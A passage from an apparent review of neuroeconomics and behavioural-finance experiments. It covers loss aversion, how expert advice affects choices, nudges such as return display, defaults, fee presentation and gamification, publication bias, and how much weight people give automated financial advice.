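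This pattern of blood flow resembles the value function of prospect theory, but other researchers disagree about the amygdala. In *The Functional and Structural Neural Basis of Individual Differences in Loss Aversion*, Canessa, Motterlini and colleagues (2013) described the earlier evidence as inconsistent, with some studies pointing to the striatum and others to the amygdala, and scanned a larger group of 56 people. Benedetto De Martino, Colin Camerer and Ralph Adolphs (2010) tested two patients with rare damage to the amygdala and found almost no loss aversion in their gambles. Two patients is a small sample, but brain damage is better evidence than a scan of what a region is needed for.

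The gambles may also have inflated measured loss aversion, because the largest possible gain was twice the largest possible loss. The scans may therefore reflect how the brain adapts to the range of sums on offer, as well as any lasting dislike of losses.

### Testing the pleasure of selling a winner

If investors get realisation utility, the pleasure of selling at a gain, reward regions of the brain should show a burst of activity at the moment of sale. In *Using Neural Data to Test a Theory of Investor Behavior*, Frydman, Barberis and colleagues (2012) had participants trade in an experimental market while in a brain scanner. Prices tended to keep moving in the same direction, so the profitable strategy was to sell losing shares and keep winning ones. All the participants still showed a strong disposition effect.

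The ventral striatum responded when participants sold at a gain, as the theory of realisation utility predicts. Participants whose brain activity fitted the theory more closely also had a stronger disposition effect.

Of the imaging results on risky choice, this one comes closest to helping an adviser because it bears on whether the disposition effect comes from a feeling or a mistaken belief. But it doesn't rule out the belief, since investors may both enjoy selling winners and expect losers to recover. A brain response to good news at the moment of sale is also hard to distinguish from pleasure in the sale itself.

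### Sweat, pulse and hormones

Bodily signals are cheaper to collect than brain scans, and some smartwatches already record a few. Andrew Lo and Dmitry Repin (2002) monitored traders at work and found that market swings set off changes in blood flow and skin conductance, a measure of sweating. Less experienced traders reacted more often. John Coates and Joe Herbert (2008) took saliva samples from 17 traders over eight days. Traders made more money on days when their morning testosterone was high, and their cortisol, a stress hormone, rose with market volatility.

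*Emotions and Cognition in Financial Decision-Making*, a journal editorial, summarises a study by Hinvest and colleagues that measured skin conductance during simulated trading. Whether emotion helped or hurt depended on how the share price was behaving. An adviser that told clients to wait whenever their pulse jumped would therefore sometimes stop a sound trade.

### Forecasting what many people will do

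Neuroforecasting uses the brain activity of a small group to predict the behaviour of a large population. Alexander Genevsky, Lester Tong and Brian Knutson (2025) found that activity in the nucleus accumbens predicted market-wide choices even when the people scanned did not resemble the market's customers. The group's own choices predicted the market only when its members resembled those customers.

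Mirre Stallen, Nicholas Borg and Knutson (2021) showed people the price charts of real shares and asked them to bet on the next move. Average activity in the anterior insula predicted when a price was about to change direction, but participants' bets did not. The result held in a group of 34 people and in a second group of 39 who saw different shares. In a 2017 study of crowdfunding, Genevsky, Carolyn Yoon and Knutson found that accumbens activity in 30 people predicted which projects would reach their funding goals, but the participants' choices did not.

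These forecasts cover the average response to a product or chart, so they are of little help in deciding what any one client should do. They are probably most useful to a seller, who could scan a few dozen people to find out which fund advertisement tempts the public most.

### Does expert advice switch off a person's own judgement?

The best-known imaging study of financial advice is *Expert Financial Advice Neurobiologically "Offloads" Financial Decision-Making under Risk* (Engelmann, Capra and colleagues, 2009). Its 24 participants chose between a sure sum and a lottery that paid 16 dollars with a probability between 1% and 99%. In half the trials, the word "accept" or "reject" above each option showed what an expert would do. The expert was Charles Noussair, an economics professor and co-author of the paper. Participants had read his credentials beforehand.

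The expert was too cautious and recommended any sure sum of at least 3.20 dollars over a gamble. For example, the expert would advise taking a sure 8 dollars over an 80% chance of 16 dollars, even though the gamble is worth 12.80 dollars on average.

Participants chose what the expert recommended in 73% of trials when they saw the advice and in 64% when it was hidden, so showing the advice raised agreement by about nine percentage points. Engelmann and colleagues also estimated that advice made participants treat likely wins as less certain, as the expert's rule would lead them to do. A second estimate of this shift was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

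In trials without advice, activity in several brain regions rose with the size of the sure sum or the value of the lottery. No region showed such a rise in trials with advice, but regions that people use to think about what others believe and intend became more active. Engelmann and colleagues concluded that expert advice "offloads" the work of calculating value from the individual's brain.

If that were right, it would worry anyone designing an automated adviser, because a user who has stopped weighing the options cannot catch a bad recommendation. But the evidence is weaker than the title implies, for several reasons.

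Engelmann and colleagues selected brain regions whose activity tracked value in trials without advice, then compared trials with and without advice in those same regions. Some of the regions will have been selected partly by chance, and that chance does not carry over to the trials with advice. The value signal would therefore look weaker with advice even if advice had no effect.

Response times do not suggest that participants did less work either. When they agreed with the expert, they took 3.2 seconds with or without advice. When they disagreed, they took 4.6 seconds with advice and 4.1 without. The average over all choices was about 3.5 seconds in both cases. Reading the advice may have offset time saved elsewhere, but a person who had handed over the decision could simply have pressed the recommended button.

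Another possible explanation is that participants weighed the advice alongside the sums of money, so their choices and brain activity depended less on the sums alone. This would weaken the measured link with value without any brain process shutting down.

In *Regional Brain Changes Occurring during Disobedience to "Experts" in Financial Decision-Making*, Suen, Brown and colleagues (2014) found some support for offloading. People who believed their advice came from a financial expert showed more activity in several brain regions without the advice than with it. People who believed the same advice came from a student showed the opposite pattern.

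### What happens when people disobey an expert

Suen and colleagues mainly wanted to see what happens when people go against advice. Their 42 participants decided whether to buy a series of shares, knowing the odds and the sums at stake. One share, for example, had a 70% chance of gaining 50 dollars and a 30% chance of losing 100, so it was worth buying because it would gain 5 dollars on average. The advice was always right at the start, right half the time in the middle and always wrong at the end.

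Both groups followed the advice less as it got worse, but the group with the "expert" gave it up more slowly. The gap appeared in the second half of the experiment, when following the advice was starting to cost them money. Over the whole session, it came to about three percentage points.

The anterior cingulate cortex, a region that becomes active when people face conflicting responses, was more active when participants in the expert group disobeyed than when participants in the other group did. Suen and colleagues concluded that people have an "obedience reflex" toward experts, and that this brain activity is partly responsible for overcoming it. Their experiment cannot show that this brain activity helps people overcome the reflex, because the activity might cause disobedience, result from it, or reflect the discomfort of disagreeing with someone who has 20 years of experience.

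Their statistics were also lenient, because they counted a cluster of cubes as active if each cube passed a weak test and the cluster was large enough. Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson (2016) ran common fMRI software on scans of people at rest, which contained no task effect. Methods that rely on cluster size often produced false positives, and did so more often when the test for each cube was weak.

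### Why recommended options seem to pay better

Advice can also change how people judge results afterwards. Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues (2011), in *The Neural Basis of Following Advice*, asked 21 participants to draw cards from four decks, 168 times in all. There were two identical good decks and two identical bad ones. Before starting, each participant received a recommendation for one deck from someone who had already played and who earned more if the participant did well.

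Participants chose the recommended deck 41.5% of the time and an equivalent deck 21.5% of the time. This preference lasted throughout the experiment, long after participants had time to learn that the two decks paid the same.

The explanation that fitted best was an outcome bonus. In standard models of learning, a person keeps an estimate of what each deck pays and adjusts it after each draw:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (payout − old estimate)

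The learning rate α controls how much each draw changes the person's estimate of a deck's value. In the outcome-bonus model, the person adds a fixed bonus to every payout from the recommended deck. If α is 0.2, the old estimate is zero and the bonus is 4, a loss of 10 from the recommended deck feels like a loss of 6 and lowers its estimate by 1.2. The same loss from another deck lowers that deck's estimate by 2. A loss of 3 from the recommended deck feels like a gain of 1.

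The scans partly supported this account. When participants had followed the advice, activity in the septal area and left caudate, which respond to rewards, rose more after gains and fell less after losses. In two other reward regions, however, responses to both gains and losses were weaker when participants had followed the advice. Biele and colleagues also acknowledge that, because participants chose when to follow the advice, other differences between the trials in which they did and did not follow it might explain the result.

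In simulations, Biele and colleagues found that learning with the bonus usually earned more than starting with high expectations for the recommended deck and then learning normally. It did worse when good and bad decks were hard to tell apart, the bonus was large and the advice was bad. Choosing investment funds resembles that unfavourable case, since a year or two of returns reveals little about which fund is better. If people treat fund results as these participants treated cards, customers steered into an expensive fund would discount its bad years while still giving it credit for good ones.

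### Advice that agrees with the user

Meshi, Biele and colleagues (2012), in *How Expert Advice Influences Decision Making*, asked 29 people in Berlin to estimate the rents of New York flats. Participants made a first estimate, saw advice that they believed came from either an estate agent or a novice like themselves, and then gave a final answer. All of the advice was the true rent, so only the label differed. The weight a person gives to advice is how far they move toward it, as a share of the distance between their first estimate and the advice. For example, someone who goes from 1,000 euros to 1,100 after advice of 2,000 has given it a weight of 0.1. Every participant gave more weight to the "expert" than to the "novice".

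Participants gave slightly more weight (a difference of 0.07) to advice close to their first estimate than to advice far from it. The ventral striatum was more active when the advice was close, and also when participants learned that an expert would advise them, before they saw any advice. Meshi and colleagues took this as a sign that people value expert advice before they receive it. Agreement may also be rewarding, which would give a chatbot that echoes its user's opinion an advantage over one that corrects it.

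Activity in one part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, also correlated with how much weight each participant gave to advice. The analysis left out trials in which participants ignored the advice completely, so it concerns how much weight people give advice once they have decided to use it.

### Human and machine advisers

Goodyear, Parasuraman and colleagues (2016), in *Advice Taking from Humans and Machines*, compared human and machine advisers directly, though not on financial decisions. Their 24 participants searched X-ray images of luggage for knives and lost 30 cents for each wrong answer. Half received advice from a supposed human expert and half from a supposed expert machine. Both groups received the same advice, which was wrong 40% of the time, and every error was a false alarm. A separate group that worked without advice did better than both.

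The group with the human adviser cut back more on following bad advice, although Goodyear and colleagues had expected people to lose trust in the machine faster. That group had also rated its adviser as more reliable at the outset, so its trust had more room to drop. The interaction between adviser, time and quality of advice was significant at the usual threshold, but the direct comparison in the second half was not clearly significant. The paper reports a p-value of 0.04 for that comparison, which is correct only for a one-sided test, and the two-sided value is about 0.08.

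Regions that people use to judge others' character were more active early on when the bad advice came from the human. This finding is plausible, but each group had only 12 people. How people respond to bad advice depends on the type of error. When Goodyear's team repeated the task with advisers that missed knives instead of raising false alarms, the machine lost more influence than the human.

Few imaging studies have examined advice from modern AI. In the best-known recent study of brain activity during chatbot use, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical activity through the scalp while 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. The ChatGPT group showed the least coordinated activity across the brain. This resembles offloading, but writing an essay with a chatbot is a different task from deciding whether to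 accept its choice of pension fund.

### Small samples and long searches

The advice studies above scanned between 21 and 42 people. Small samples can miss real effects, and they exaggerate the effects they find. With 16 participants, a correlation between brain activity and behaviour must exceed about 0.50 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation is 0.2, a study of that size can report it as significant only by overestimating it. Even in the larger sample of Meshi and colleagues, the correlation of 0.49 between brain activity and weight on advice is compatible with a true value from about 0.15 to 0.73.

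Searching the whole brain makes this worse, because researchers who pick the spot with the strongest correlation and then report the correlation at that spot will overstate it. For this reason, Goodyear and colleagues did not run further tests on the regions they had found.

*Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that the links between brain activity and appetite for risk vary with how researchers measure that appetite. Researchers can't use a scan to determine which questionnaire or gamble captures a client's real attitude to risk, because they need one of those measures to interpret the scan.

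### From an active region to a state of mind

Several of these studies infer a feeling from a location: the insula was active, so the person was anxious. This is reverse inference, and its strength depends on how often the region is active for other reasons. For a mental state M and an active region A, Bayes' rule gives

P(M | A) = P(A | M) × P(M) / P(A)

Suppose the insula is active in 60% of tasks that make people anxious and 30% of those that do not, and that one task in three makes people anxious. The insula is then active in 0.6 × ⅓ + 0.3 × ⅔ = 40% of all tasks, and half of those tasks make people anxious. Seeing the insula active raises the probability of anxiety from 33% to 50%.

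These figures are invented, but the insula is active in a great many imaging experiments, including ones about pain, taste and difficult thinking. That weakens Kuhnen and Knutson's reading of insula activity as anxiety, and Engelmann and colleagues' claim that it signals the risk of defying an expert. Frydman and colleagues have a stronger case because they started from a theory that predicted where and when activity should appear, but their test still assumes that activity in the striatum reflects pleasure.

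### Seventy teams and one dataset

For *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave the same brain scans to 70 research teams and asked them to test the same nine hypotheses. The scans came from 108 people deciding whether to accept 50/50 gambles like those Tom and colleagues had used. For half of the participants, the largest possible gain was twice the largest possible loss, while for the other half, gains and losses had the same range.

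No two teams analysed the data in the same way. Each had to decide how much to blur the images, how to correct for head movement, where a brain region begins and ends, and how strict a threshold to apply. These choices were all defensible, but they often changed the result.

Most teams found support for only one hypothesis. In the group with unequal ranges, 84% of teams found that activity in the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex fell as possible losses grew. Only about 6% reported an effect for each of the three hypotheses about the amygdala, in line with what Tom and colleagues found. Between 21% and 37% reported an effect for each of the other five, which included the hypothesis that the striatum becomes more active as possible gains grow, half of the pattern Tom and colleagues reported.

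The teams' underlying brain maps agreed more than their yes-or-no conclusions did, and combining the maps across teams produced a clearer consensus. Scans of risky choice therefore contain a signal, but one team's conclusion is an unreliable guide to it. Every advice study described here was analyzed by a single team.

### Does any design advice rest on brain data alone?

None of the imaging findings supports a design rule by itself, because a rule for presenting options has to predict what people will do, and scans measure brain activity while they choose. However, the choices participants made in several of the experiments are useful evidence about design.

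Kuhnen and Knutson suggested that casinos offer free drinks and surprise gifts because signs of reward activate the nucleus accumbens and push guests toward risk. Knutson, Wimmer and colleagues (2008), in *Nucleus accumbens activation mediates the influence of reward cues*, tested the idea on 15 heterosexual men, who took more financial risk when they expected to see erotic pictures. Accumbens activity accounted for part of the effect. Designers who want to keep animations and prizes away from risky products can cite this change in behaviour, and the brain scans do not strengthen their case. The evidence is weak until someone tests the effect on an investment app, because the study used only 15 men and one kind of picture.

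Meshi and colleagues and Suen and colleagues both showed that people give the same advice more weight when it seems to come from an expert. In Suen's experiment, the expert label also led people to keep following advice after it had turned bad. This is a reason not to present a chatbot as an expert without evidence that its advice is good.

If people offload their thinking to automated advice, it may be good practice to ask for their own view before showing a recommendation, so that they do some of the thinking. Engelmann and colleagues did not test this, and people who commit to a poor first answer might resist good advice. An experiment on choices is needed to find out whether asking first helps.

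Scanning a client's brain would tell an adviser little that asking would not. Häusler, Kuhnen and colleagues (2018), in *Preferences and beliefs about financial risk taking*, linked activity in the anterior insula to whether people said they traded shares in real life. People's attitudes to risk and their beliefs about it mediated this link, and an adviser can ask about both directly, if imperfectly, with a questionnaire.

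Brain data can still suggest which designs are worth testing. If selling at a gain is pleasurable in itself, making the purchase price less prominent should weaken the urge to sell winners. Frydman and Antonio Rangel tested that prediction by changing what traders saw on the screen and measuring what they sold.

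## Experiments on how options are displayed

In Frydman and Rangel's experimental market (2014), making the purchase price less prominent on the screen weakened the disposition effect by about a quarter. An automated adviser makes similar display choices, such as how often to report returns and over what period, which option to preselect, how many funds to list, how to express fees and whether to reward activity. Researchers have tested most of these choices, either by showing people different versions at random or by studying a rule change that altered the display for only some savers.

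### How often people see their returns

Myopic loss aversion implies that people will hold more shares if they see their returns less often. Thaler, Tversky and colleagues (1997) tested this in *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking*. Students divided money between a bond-like fund and a share-like fund, and had to learn from the results how each behaved. Some saw returns for every simulated month and others only for every simulated year. By the end, the yearly group had 28.7 percentage points more of their money in the share-like fund. Students also took more risk when the researchers raised all the payoffs enough to eliminate losses, which suggests that seeing losses had put them off.

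Most later experiments use a simpler bet that Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters designed in 1997. In each round, a player can stake money on a one-in-three chance of a 250% profit, with a two-in-three chance of losing the stake. On average the bet gains

⅓ × 250 − ⅔ × 100 = 16.7%.

Each bet of 100 has a two-in-three chance of losing and a one-in-three chance of winning 250, so a player who checks after every round sees a loss two-thirds of the time. Because one win outweighs two losses, a player who sees only the total of three equal bets sees a loss only if all three fail, which has a probability of (⅔)³, or about 30%. Players who bet and saw results three rounds at a time staked 16.9 percentage points more of their money than players who did so every round.

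Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016), in *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, tested the idea on professional currency traders. They invited the traders to try a new trading platform without telling them that it was an experiment. Each trader received 1 million pounds of platform money to invest in a fund tied to the US dollar, and kept one five-hundredth of any profit as trading credit. One group saw the fund's price update every second, and the other saw it update every four hours. Both groups could trade at any time. Over the last two of the ten trading days, the traders with four-hourly prices held 36.4% of their money in the fund, compared with 27.4% for the others. They also made 53% more profit.

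The profit figure is a poor guide to ordinary investments. Larson and colleagues built the fund to rise slightly more on good news than it fell on bad news, and in one week it produced unusually high returns, so anyone who held more of it earned more. The analysis included only 151 of the 342 traders who registered, partly because many never logged in. The gap between the groups opened only in the last three days. The traders did not know at first that the fund tended to rise, and second-by-second prices may have made the trend harder to spot. If so, the traders with four-hourly prices may have held more because they had learned more about the fund, and loss aversion may have had little to do with it.

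Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2016), in *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk-Taking?*, tested whether a financial firm could get its clients to hold more shares by reporting returns less often. They gave 597 US adults $325 each to divide among four real funds holding US shares, foreign shares, bonds and cash-like assets. A year later, each person received whatever the portfolio was worth. The researchers paid half the participants to look at their returns every week and the other half every six months. The two groups' initial allocations to shares were almost identical, with the six-monthly group investing 0.03 percentage points less. The 95% confidence interval excludes an increase of more than 3.6 points, an eighth of the effect in the 1997 experiment. The groups did not differ significantly halfway through the year or at the end either.

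Participants could also log in whenever they liked, and those in the six-monthly group did so about 16 times without a prompt, so they saw their balance far more often than scheduled. The study is therefore a weaker test of the psychology, but it better shows what an adviser can achieve, since clients can usually check their accounts at any time.

In a second experiment, Beshears and colleagues changed the Gneezy and Potters bet step by step to find out why their result differed from earlier ones. With the original bet, seeing three results at once raised stakes by 15.8 points. The effect disappeared when the bet instead gained 25% or lost 10% at the same odds, even though seeing three results at once still cut the chance of seeing a loss from 67% to 30%. It also disappeared when participants had to wait weeks for the results. Beshears and colleagues suspect that the original bet makes it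 unusually easy to reason that three tries should bring one win, and that one win more than pays for all three.

Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, disagree. They repeated the exercise with 2,245 students, made the bet more realistic in several ways, including smaller returns, compounding and longer horizons, and found myopic loss aversion in every version. Beshears and colleagues had tested each altered bet on samples of about 80 people, too few to detect a modest effect, so both teams' results make sense if the effect is real but smaller than the early studies suggested. In the year-long experiment, however, people with real funds and free access to their balance hardly reacted. An adviser that sends fewer statements should therefore expect little change in how much its clients invest in shares.

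### Which period the returns cover

A twelve-month return is less likely to be negative than a one-month return. For the shares in Benartzi and Thaler's example, about 34% of twelve-month returns are negative, compared with about 45% of one-month returns.

Israel's government prohibited retirement funds from displaying returns for periods shorter than twelve months. Savers could still get the same information, but they no longer saw it first. *The Display of Information and Household Investment Behavior* (Shaton, 2017) compares these funds with ordinary mutual funds, which the rule did not cover. After the change, savers moved less money in response to past returns and shifted towards riskier retirement funds. Trading volume fell by about 30% relative to the mutual funds, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business.

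This is strong evidence because the rule applied to real pension savings across a whole industry. The finding still depends on the assumption that the two kinds of fund would otherwise have followed the same path. Shaton drew no conclusion about whether savers' decisions improved, and fund totals aren't enough to tell, because moving into riskier funds helps a young saver who was too cautious but can hurt someone about to retire.

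The year-long experiment by Beshears and colleagues shows that displaying returns over a longer period does not always make shares more attractive. Some participants saw a graph of past one-year returns for each type of asset, and others saw annualised five-year returns. The five-year graph raised the amount in US shares by 4.2 percentage points but lowered the amount in foreign shares by 6.2, so the total in shares barely changed. Foreign shares stood out in the one-year graph because their best year was twice as good as the best year for US shares. Averaging over five years made that lead much smaller.

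Benartzi and Thaler had reported far larger effects in 1999. When they showed people simulated returns over thirty years instead of one, the proportion of money people put in equities rose by 19 to 41 percentage points. In the experiment by Beshears and colleagues, seeing a graph mattered more than the graph's time scale. Participants who saw either graph put 9 to 11 percentage points more in equities than those who saw none, which suggests that some people hadn't known how well equities had done.

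### Defaults

The best-known evidence on defaults comes from Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001), who studied a large US company that began enrolling new employees in its 401(k) plan, a workplace retirement account, unless they opted out. Among employees hired after the change, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before. By default, employees contributed 3% of their salary to a low-risk money market fund. Most new participants kept both settings, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination.

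The default enrolled people who might otherwise have stayed out of the plan for years, but it also left many of them saving little in a fund that was unlikely to grow much.

Some of the early gap between automatic and voluntary enrolment would have closed anyway. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that about 25% of employees who had to sign up for themselves were in the plan a month after being hired, and about 80% after 20 months. For many people, automatic enrolment mainly brings forward a decision they would have made later.

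In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine 401(k) plans that had adopted automatic enrolment or automatic escalation, in which contributions rise each year unless the employee refuses. Many employees left their jobs, often before they had earned the full right to their employer's matching contributions. Many then withdrew a large part of their savings, and others opted out of the increases. After accounting for these effects, the researchers found that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income, or 300 dollars a year on a salary of 50,000 dollars.

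The Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time* reports that at firms that adopted automatic enrolment and escalation together, the gain in saving was 3.5% of income under optimistic assumptions about employees' behaviour and 0.8% with their actual behaviour. At firms that added escalation to existing automatic enrolment, the corresponding gains were 1.8% and 0.3%.

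These results are consistent with Madrian and Shea, who measured how many people joined the plan and what settings they kept. A robo-adviser that counted only new accounts would see a large effect from preselecting a monthly contribution, but would not notice if clients later emptied those accounts. The long-run gain can still matter in total, because about 40% of US private-sector workers take part in plans with automatic enrolment, according to the NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving*.

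### Menus and equal splits

People who do make a choice often spread their money evenly over the options on the menu. Benartzi and Thaler (2001) asked University of California employees to divide their retirement contributions between two funds. They varied which two they offered, choosing from a share fund, a bond fund, and a balanced fund that was half shares and half bonds. The table compares the employees' average holdings of shares with what an equal split would produce.

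| Funds on offer | Money in shares | Money in shares with an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and bonds | 54% | 50% |
| Shares and balanced | 73% | 75% |
| Bonds and balanced | 35% | 25% |

The employees could have chosen the same mix of shares and bonds from more than one menu. For example, to put half their money in shares, they could have split it equally between shares and bonds or put it all in the balanced fund. But their average exposure to shares was more than twice as high with one menu as with another.

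Longer menus seem to have less influence on risk. Gur Huberman and Wei Jiang (2006) examined the records of more than half a million participants in US retirement plans. People typically used three or four funds no matter how many their plan offered, and often split their contributions evenly among those funds. The proportion of share funds on the menu had little effect on how much they held in shares.

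People offered a menu of four funds tend to use nearly all of them. In a year-long experiment by Beshears and colleagues, participants put money in an average of 3.66 of the four. This tendency is likely to be strongest with chatbots, which often answer investing questions with a short list. A user who is given three share funds and one bond fund may well end up with about three-quarters of their money in shares, whether or not that suits them.

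### Making fees visible

The index fund experiment by Choi and colleagues tested several reasons why people might pay more for the same portfolio. Participants could not use any of the funds' services, so better service could not explain why they failed to minimise fees. To test whether fees were too hard to find in a prospectus, the researchers displayed them prominently. Participants then put more money in the cheaper funds, but still did not minimise fees.

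Displaying information prominently could also make choices worse. When Choi and colleagues highlighted each fund's annual return since its launch, participants moved money towards the funds with the highest returns, even though the differences mostly reflected when each fund opened. The researchers also found that participants who chose expensive funds were less confident about their choices, so such people may be open to advice.

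The unit in which an adviser shows a fee matters too. Justine Hastings and Lydia Tejeda-Ashton (2008) asked Mexican workers to choose between pension funds and showed them the fees either as percentages or in pesos. Workers with little financial knowledge gave more weight to fees shown in pesos.

Mexico's pension regulator also combined fees into one number, which it published as an index. Pension funds there charged one fee on contributions and another on balances, much like the entry and annual charges in the opening case of the saver with two index funds. Fabian Duarte and Hastings (2012) found that workers, who had previously given fees little attention, responded strongly to the index. However, the index did not reflect what each worker would pay, which depends on the worker's own balance and contributions. Funds also adjusted their fees with the index in mind. An adviser that knows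 a saver's balance and time horizon can avoid the first problem by calculating each fund's cost for that person in euros.

### Points, prizes and notifications

Two regulators have used simulated trading to test features that trading apps borrowed from games and social media. The Ontario Securities Commission's *OSC study finds gamification techniques influence retail investors* describes a trial in which 2,430 people traded with 10,000 dollars of play money. Some received points of little or no value for buying and selling, and others saw a list of the most traded stocks. The commission's follow-up, *Gamification Revisited* (2024), compared a normal app with one that had a social feed and one that let users copy other people's trades, and measured how much of users' trading went into stocks that these features promoted.

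*Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment, run in the United Kingdom for the FCA with more than 9,000 people. The experiment tested flashing prices, push notifications, a leaderboard of traders, and points combined with a prize draw. Finextra's *Trading app gamification can increase risk taking* gives the main results. The table shows each change relative to a version of the app without the feature.

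| Feature | Regulator | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Points for trading | Ontario Securities Commission | 39% more trades |
| List of most traded stocks | Ontario Securities Commission | 14% more likely to trade the listed stocks |
| Social feed | Ontario Securities Commission | 12% more of trading volume in promoted stocks |
| Copying other traders | Ontario Securities Commission | 18% more of trading volume in promoted stocks |
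| Points and a prize draw | FCA | 12% more trades, and a 6% larger share of them in risky investments |
| Push notifications | FCA | 11% more trades, and an 8% larger share of them in risky investments |

Points increased trading by 39% in one regulator's trial and 12% in the other's, so neither figure reliably predicts the effect in a particular app. People may also trade more casually in a simulation than with their savings. Still, both trials found an increase, and frequent trading usually lowers investors' returns because each trade has a cost.

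The FCA also found some evidence of larger effects on women, younger participants and people with lower financial literacy. A feature that looks harmless on average could therefore mainly harm the users who know least about investing. The FCA's *Occasional Paper 66* found that customers of real apps with more of these features had worse returns, though people who like to trade may also prefer such apps.

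### Why published effects are too large

Published trials make nudges look far more effective than they are in practice. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared trials from academic journals with all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two of the largest US nudge units. These units are teams that test changes to government letters, forms and messages. Nudges raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted, such as signing up for a programme, by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

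DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Suppose 17.5% of people normally sign up for a savings plan and a clearer letter truly raises this by 1.4 points. In a trial with 400 people in each group, the standard error of the measured difference is about 2.7 points, so the result is statistically significant only if the measured increase is at least 5.3 points. About one trial in 13 will reach that by luck, and the average measured increase in those trials will be about 6.5 points. If journals publish only those trials, readers will conclude that the letter works more than four times as well as it does.

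Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges. The nudge units mostly changed letters, emails and reminders, and rarely changed defaults. The 1.4-point average therefore gives an adviser a reasonable estimate of the effect of rewording a message, but a poor estimate of the effect of preselecting an option.

Researchers have argued more fiercely over *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022), a review of more than 200 studies. Mertens and colleagues estimated an average effect of d = 0.43, where d is the difference in average outcome between the nudged and comparison groups, divided by the outcome's standard deviation. If outcomes follow a bell curve, an effect of that size puts the average nudged person ahead of about two-thirds of the comparison group. They found moderate publication bias but still concluded that nudges work.

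Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They combined several statistical models that estimate how much more likely significant results are to be published, then give more weight to the kinds of results that are published less often. Their corrected average effect was 0.04, which would put the average nudged person ahead of only 52% of the comparison group. According to Replication Index's review of the dispute, *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), another team, led by Barnabas Szaszi, used a single model of this kind and got −0.01.

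Some nudges may work even if the average effect is about zero. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that averaging such different studies produces a meaningless number, with or without a correction. A pension default, for example, is very different from a smaller plate at a buffet. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions*, add that the same nudge can be highly effective in some conditions and ineffective in others. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a newer analysis with the same problem. It pools 14 earlier meta-analyses covering about 30 million people and again finds an average close to zero after correction.

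Research on return display shows how selective publication could happen. Beshears and colleagues ran the original Gneezy and Potters bet twice, with 80 people each time. Seeing results less often raised stakes by 4.8 points in the first group, which was not statistically significant, and by 26.9 points in the second. If separate teams had run the two groups, the first team might not have published, leaving only the larger effect on record. Larson and colleagues also found a significant effect in a small sample, 151 traders, so the true effect on professionals is probably smaller than the reported one.

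This problem affects the regulators' trials less because they had thousands of participants, and the figures for automatic enrolment come from large companies' records. For everyday changes to wording and layout, it is more realistic to expect the nudge units' 1.4 percentage points. That effect is small for any one client, but an automated adviser that sent the same message to a million people would change what about 14,000 of them do.

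## Experiments on whether people follow automated advice

Rewording a message changes what one or two people in a hundred do. Recommending a specific portfolio changes what far more people do, although most adopt only part of the recommendation. Experimenters have measured how far people shift their choices toward automated advice, whether they shift further when the advice comes from a human, and which features of an adviser affect the size of the shift.

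### Measuring how far people move

Most of these experiments have the same three steps as the brain-imaging study of New York rents. A participant gives a first answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. Researchers then calculate the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it in full.

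A portfolio consists of several numbers that must add up to 100%, so it needs a longer formula. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) use one in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, a study of Korean pension savers. For each fund, they multiply the change the person made by the change the adviser recommended. They add up the results and divide by the sum of the squared recommended changes. Take an invented client with three funds:

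| | Cash | Bonds | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| First portfolio | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Recommended portfolio | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Final portfolio | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Recommended change | −40 | 0 | +40 |
| Actual change | −30 | +20 | +10 |

weight on advice = [(−30 × −40) + (20 × 0) + (10 × 40)] / [(−40)² + 0² + 40²] = 1,600 / 3,200 = 0.5

This client took money out of cash, as recommended, but put most of it into bonds, which the adviser had not suggested. A client who only moved 20 points from cash to shares would also have a weight of 0.5. To tell the two apart, the researchers calculate how closely the direction of a client's change matches the direction of the recommended change, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means an unrelated one. The client who bought only shares scores 1, and the client who bought mostly bonds scores about 0.76.

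### Why people stop part of the way

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, participants moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

Moving part of the way is often sensible, because averaging two estimates cancels some of the error in each. If the two errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

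s² / (s² + a²)

where s is the typical size of the person's own error and a is the typical size of the adviser's. When the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. When the adviser's typical error is half as large, it is 0.8. A weight of 48% is therefore about right for an adviser no better than oneself, and too low for an expert.

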